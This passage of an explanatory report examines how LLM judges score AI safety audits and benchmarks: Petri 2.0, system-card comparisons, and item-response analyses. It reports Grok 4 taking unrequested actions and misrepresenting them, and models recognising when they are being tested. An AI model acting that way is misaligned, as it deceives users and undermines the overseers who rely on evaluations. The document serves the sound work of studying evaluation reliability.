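Unlike the last two studies, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) compared several targets. Anthropic audited ten targets to test whether more realistic scenarios made them less likely to recognise an evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 conducted the audits, and Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored every transcript.

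Anthropic used the same auditors and judges for its main comparison of models. Each auditor ran all 181 seeds once on each target, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores per target on each criterion. The published results are averages of these scores.

| Effect | Can the individual scores reveal it? | What happens in the average |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of one judge relative to the others | Yes | It shifts all targets about equally |
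| One judge's leniency toward a target | Yes, relative to the other judges | A third of it remains |
| An auditor that is better at provoking one target | Yes, relative to the other auditor | Half of it remains |
| Centrality of one judge relative to the others | Yes, with separate thresholds | It narrows the gaps between targets |
| Random noise in one judge's scores | No, because each judge scored a transcript once | It shrinks, but the size is unknown |
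| Drift | No, because there was one round of scoring | It may distort comparisons with later audits |
| A bias that all three judges share | No | All of it remains |

With the individual scores, an analyst could also check whether GPT-5.1 scores transcripts differently when it was the auditor, which can't be determined from the average.

A panel with judges from three developers limits own-family preference but still favors some targets over others. Suppose each judge scores its own developer's models 0.9 points too low for deception on a scale from 1 to 10. The panel's average is then 0.3 points too low for Claude, Gemini and GPT models, but Grok models get no such reduction because xAI has no judge on the panel.

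Grok 4 had an elevated score for deceiving users. Anthropic examined the transcripts and found that Grok often took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain the result, though it could have widened the gap.

An average can also hide disagreement about a single transcript. Scores of 10, 1 and 1 have the same average as three 4s, but the 10 may mean that one judge detected a serious failure that the others missed. Averaging across transcripts can hide a failure even when the judges agree on it. If they all score one of a target's transcripts 10 and the other 361 transcripts 1, the target's average is 1.02.

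Each transcript has three of the 1,086 scores, so the scores are not all independent. If two judges' scores correlate at .7, the three scores for a transcript carry about as much information as 1.25 independent ones, and the full set about as much as 450. A confidence interval calculated as if all the scores were independent would be too narrow.

### Audit scores in system cards

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, use judge scores to compare releases. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 did better than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on its automated behavioural audit. In September, it described Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

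To support such a comparison, a developer would need to show that the judge makes similar errors on each model's transcripts. High agreement with people on a pooled sample does not show this, because agreement can be high even when the judge's false-alarm rates differ between models. A small regression needs stronger evidence than a large one, since a smaller difference in the judge's errors could produce the same result.

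The Mythos 5.2 figures for awareness of being tested show how much the size of the gap matters. In cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

If Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were really equal, a difference of about 1.5 points between the judge's false-alarm rates for the two models could produce the one-point gap between them. Explaining the 11-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 the same way would require a difference of about 16 points. The larger gap is harder to explain as judge error, but ruling out that explanation would require knowing the judge's error rates.

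cheema criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for confusing wording and incomplete disclosure of these results. He also argues that it gives little or no estimate of how awareness of a test changes the model's behaviour. Even a perfectly accurate judge could not supply that estimate by scoring one set of transcripts, because it requires comparing the model's behaviour with and without the awareness.

### A hard item or a severe judge

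Many safety benchmarks use only one judge, which makes it impossible to separate the difficulty of a test item from the severity of the judge. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item-response models to eight benchmarks and 192 target models. Each benchmark had its own prescribed scoring method. For target *m* and item *i*, their model is

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_i(θ_m − b_i)))

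Here θ is the target's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination. On most of the benchmarks, a pass means the target refused a harmful request. The equation has no term for the judge. If we add one for severity, *s*, the part in brackets becomes θ_m − b_i − s. An item of difficulty 1 with a judge of severity 0 then has the same pass probabilities as an item of difficulty 0 with a judge of severity 1.

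Testing more targets doesn't separate *b* from *s*, because they always appear as a sum. Having a second judge score the same responses would show how much the two judges differ in severity, but not any severity they share.

Without a judge term, the study's main finding is also harder to interpret. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors explained 77% of the variance in the targets' abilities, but these factors also separate the benchmarks by scoring method.

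| Factor | Benchmarks | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB, OR-Bench-Hard | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Searches for fixed strings of text |

AdvBench, like HarmBench, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it shares a factor with Health-ORSC, which tests responses to health questions. AdvBench and Health-ORSC may measure a similar ability, or their scores may correlate because string searches make similar mistakes on both. Rescoring the saved responses to all eight benchmarks with the same judges would help distinguish these explanations. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names are not validated constructs.

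The fitted models were also used to build much shorter tests, partly by choosing items with high discrimination. Random judging errors lower an item's estimated discrimination, so a short test will tend to leave out items that the judge scores erratically. This makes the scores more precise, but the test may no longer cover the kinds of harm that are hardest to judge.

The method for detecting a changed target has a similar limitation. It compares a target's ability on a new 40-item test with an earlier estimate, but the estimated ability could shift in the same way if the provider had updated the judge instead. An auditor would need to rescore old responses before concluding that the target had changed.

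Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined HarmBench results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Two judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, had scored each response. Stewart and colleagues averaged the two scores and counted a response as a pass only if both were perfect.

This rule makes the pair more severe than either judge alone. If each judge independently denies a perfect score to 5% of good responses, nearly 10% of good responses fail. Averaging the scores also hides which judge was harsher.

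Stewart and colleagues found that one underlying ability could not account for the results. A statistical model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests within a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better. The copyright ability differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a text depends on what a language model has memorised as well as whether it refuses.

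Matching OpenAI and Anthropic models on a single estimated ability score left 13 items that favoured one developer's models over the other's. Matching them separately on each of the three abilities left only one such item.

This comparison can't rule out favouritism by the judges. If GPT-4o were equally lenient toward OpenAI's models on every item, those models' estimated abilities would rise. The researchers would then match them with Anthropic models that were really better, and no individual item would stand out. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that their data inherit the judges' biases and that HarmBench's original scoring method could give different results.

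### The main threat to each use of a score

A judge can be adequate for one use of safety scores and misleading for another. The table lists five common uses and the rater effect that threatens each most.

| Use | Question | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Which target behaves better? | Differential rater functioning |
| Absolute rate | How often does this target fail? | Severity |
| Threshold | Does this transcript need human review? | Centrality |
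| Trend | Is the new model better than last year's? | Drift |
| Profile | Which kinds of misbehaviour does this target show? | Halo |

A judge that is equally severe toward every target can leave the ranking unchanged. But if it applies different standards to different targets, it can reverse the ranking, as in the example of Targets A and B. Those differences can come from own-family preference or from the judge's reaction to a target's style, language or typical response length.

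When failures are rare, even a small error in the judge's severity can distort an absolute failure rate, because the error affects the large number of good outputs. The rate also depends on the choice of scenarios. Anthropic warns that Petri's absolute scores depend largely on how many seeds could provoke the behaviour, a number it calls largely arbitrary. Even with a perfectly calibrated judge, the scores would therefore not measure how often a target fails in ordinary use.

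Developers also use thresholds to decide which transcripts people review. Anthropic says Petri's scores help researchers find the most concerning ones. Centrality is especially harmful here because it pulls down the highest scores, so a transcript that deserves an 8 may fall just below the cut-off. A judge that scores every transcript too low can cause the same miss, but checking its average score would reveal the problem.

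A trend in scores can change because of a new judge version or new scenarios. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several targets' scores for unprompted initiative fell. Anthropic thinks this is probably because some targets missed or ignored opportunities to misbehave that were now less obvious. A developer comparing the old and new scores could mistake the drop for safer behaviour, even if the judge had not changed.

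A profile depends on differences between the scores for each criterion, and halo reduces those differences. Using a separate judge for each criterion might not help if the judges understood the criteria differently. In the May 2026 study, the same judge sometimes took "cultural sensitivity" to mean mentioning a user's culture and sometimes took it to mean avoiding stereotypes, so even a score without halo could have meant either.
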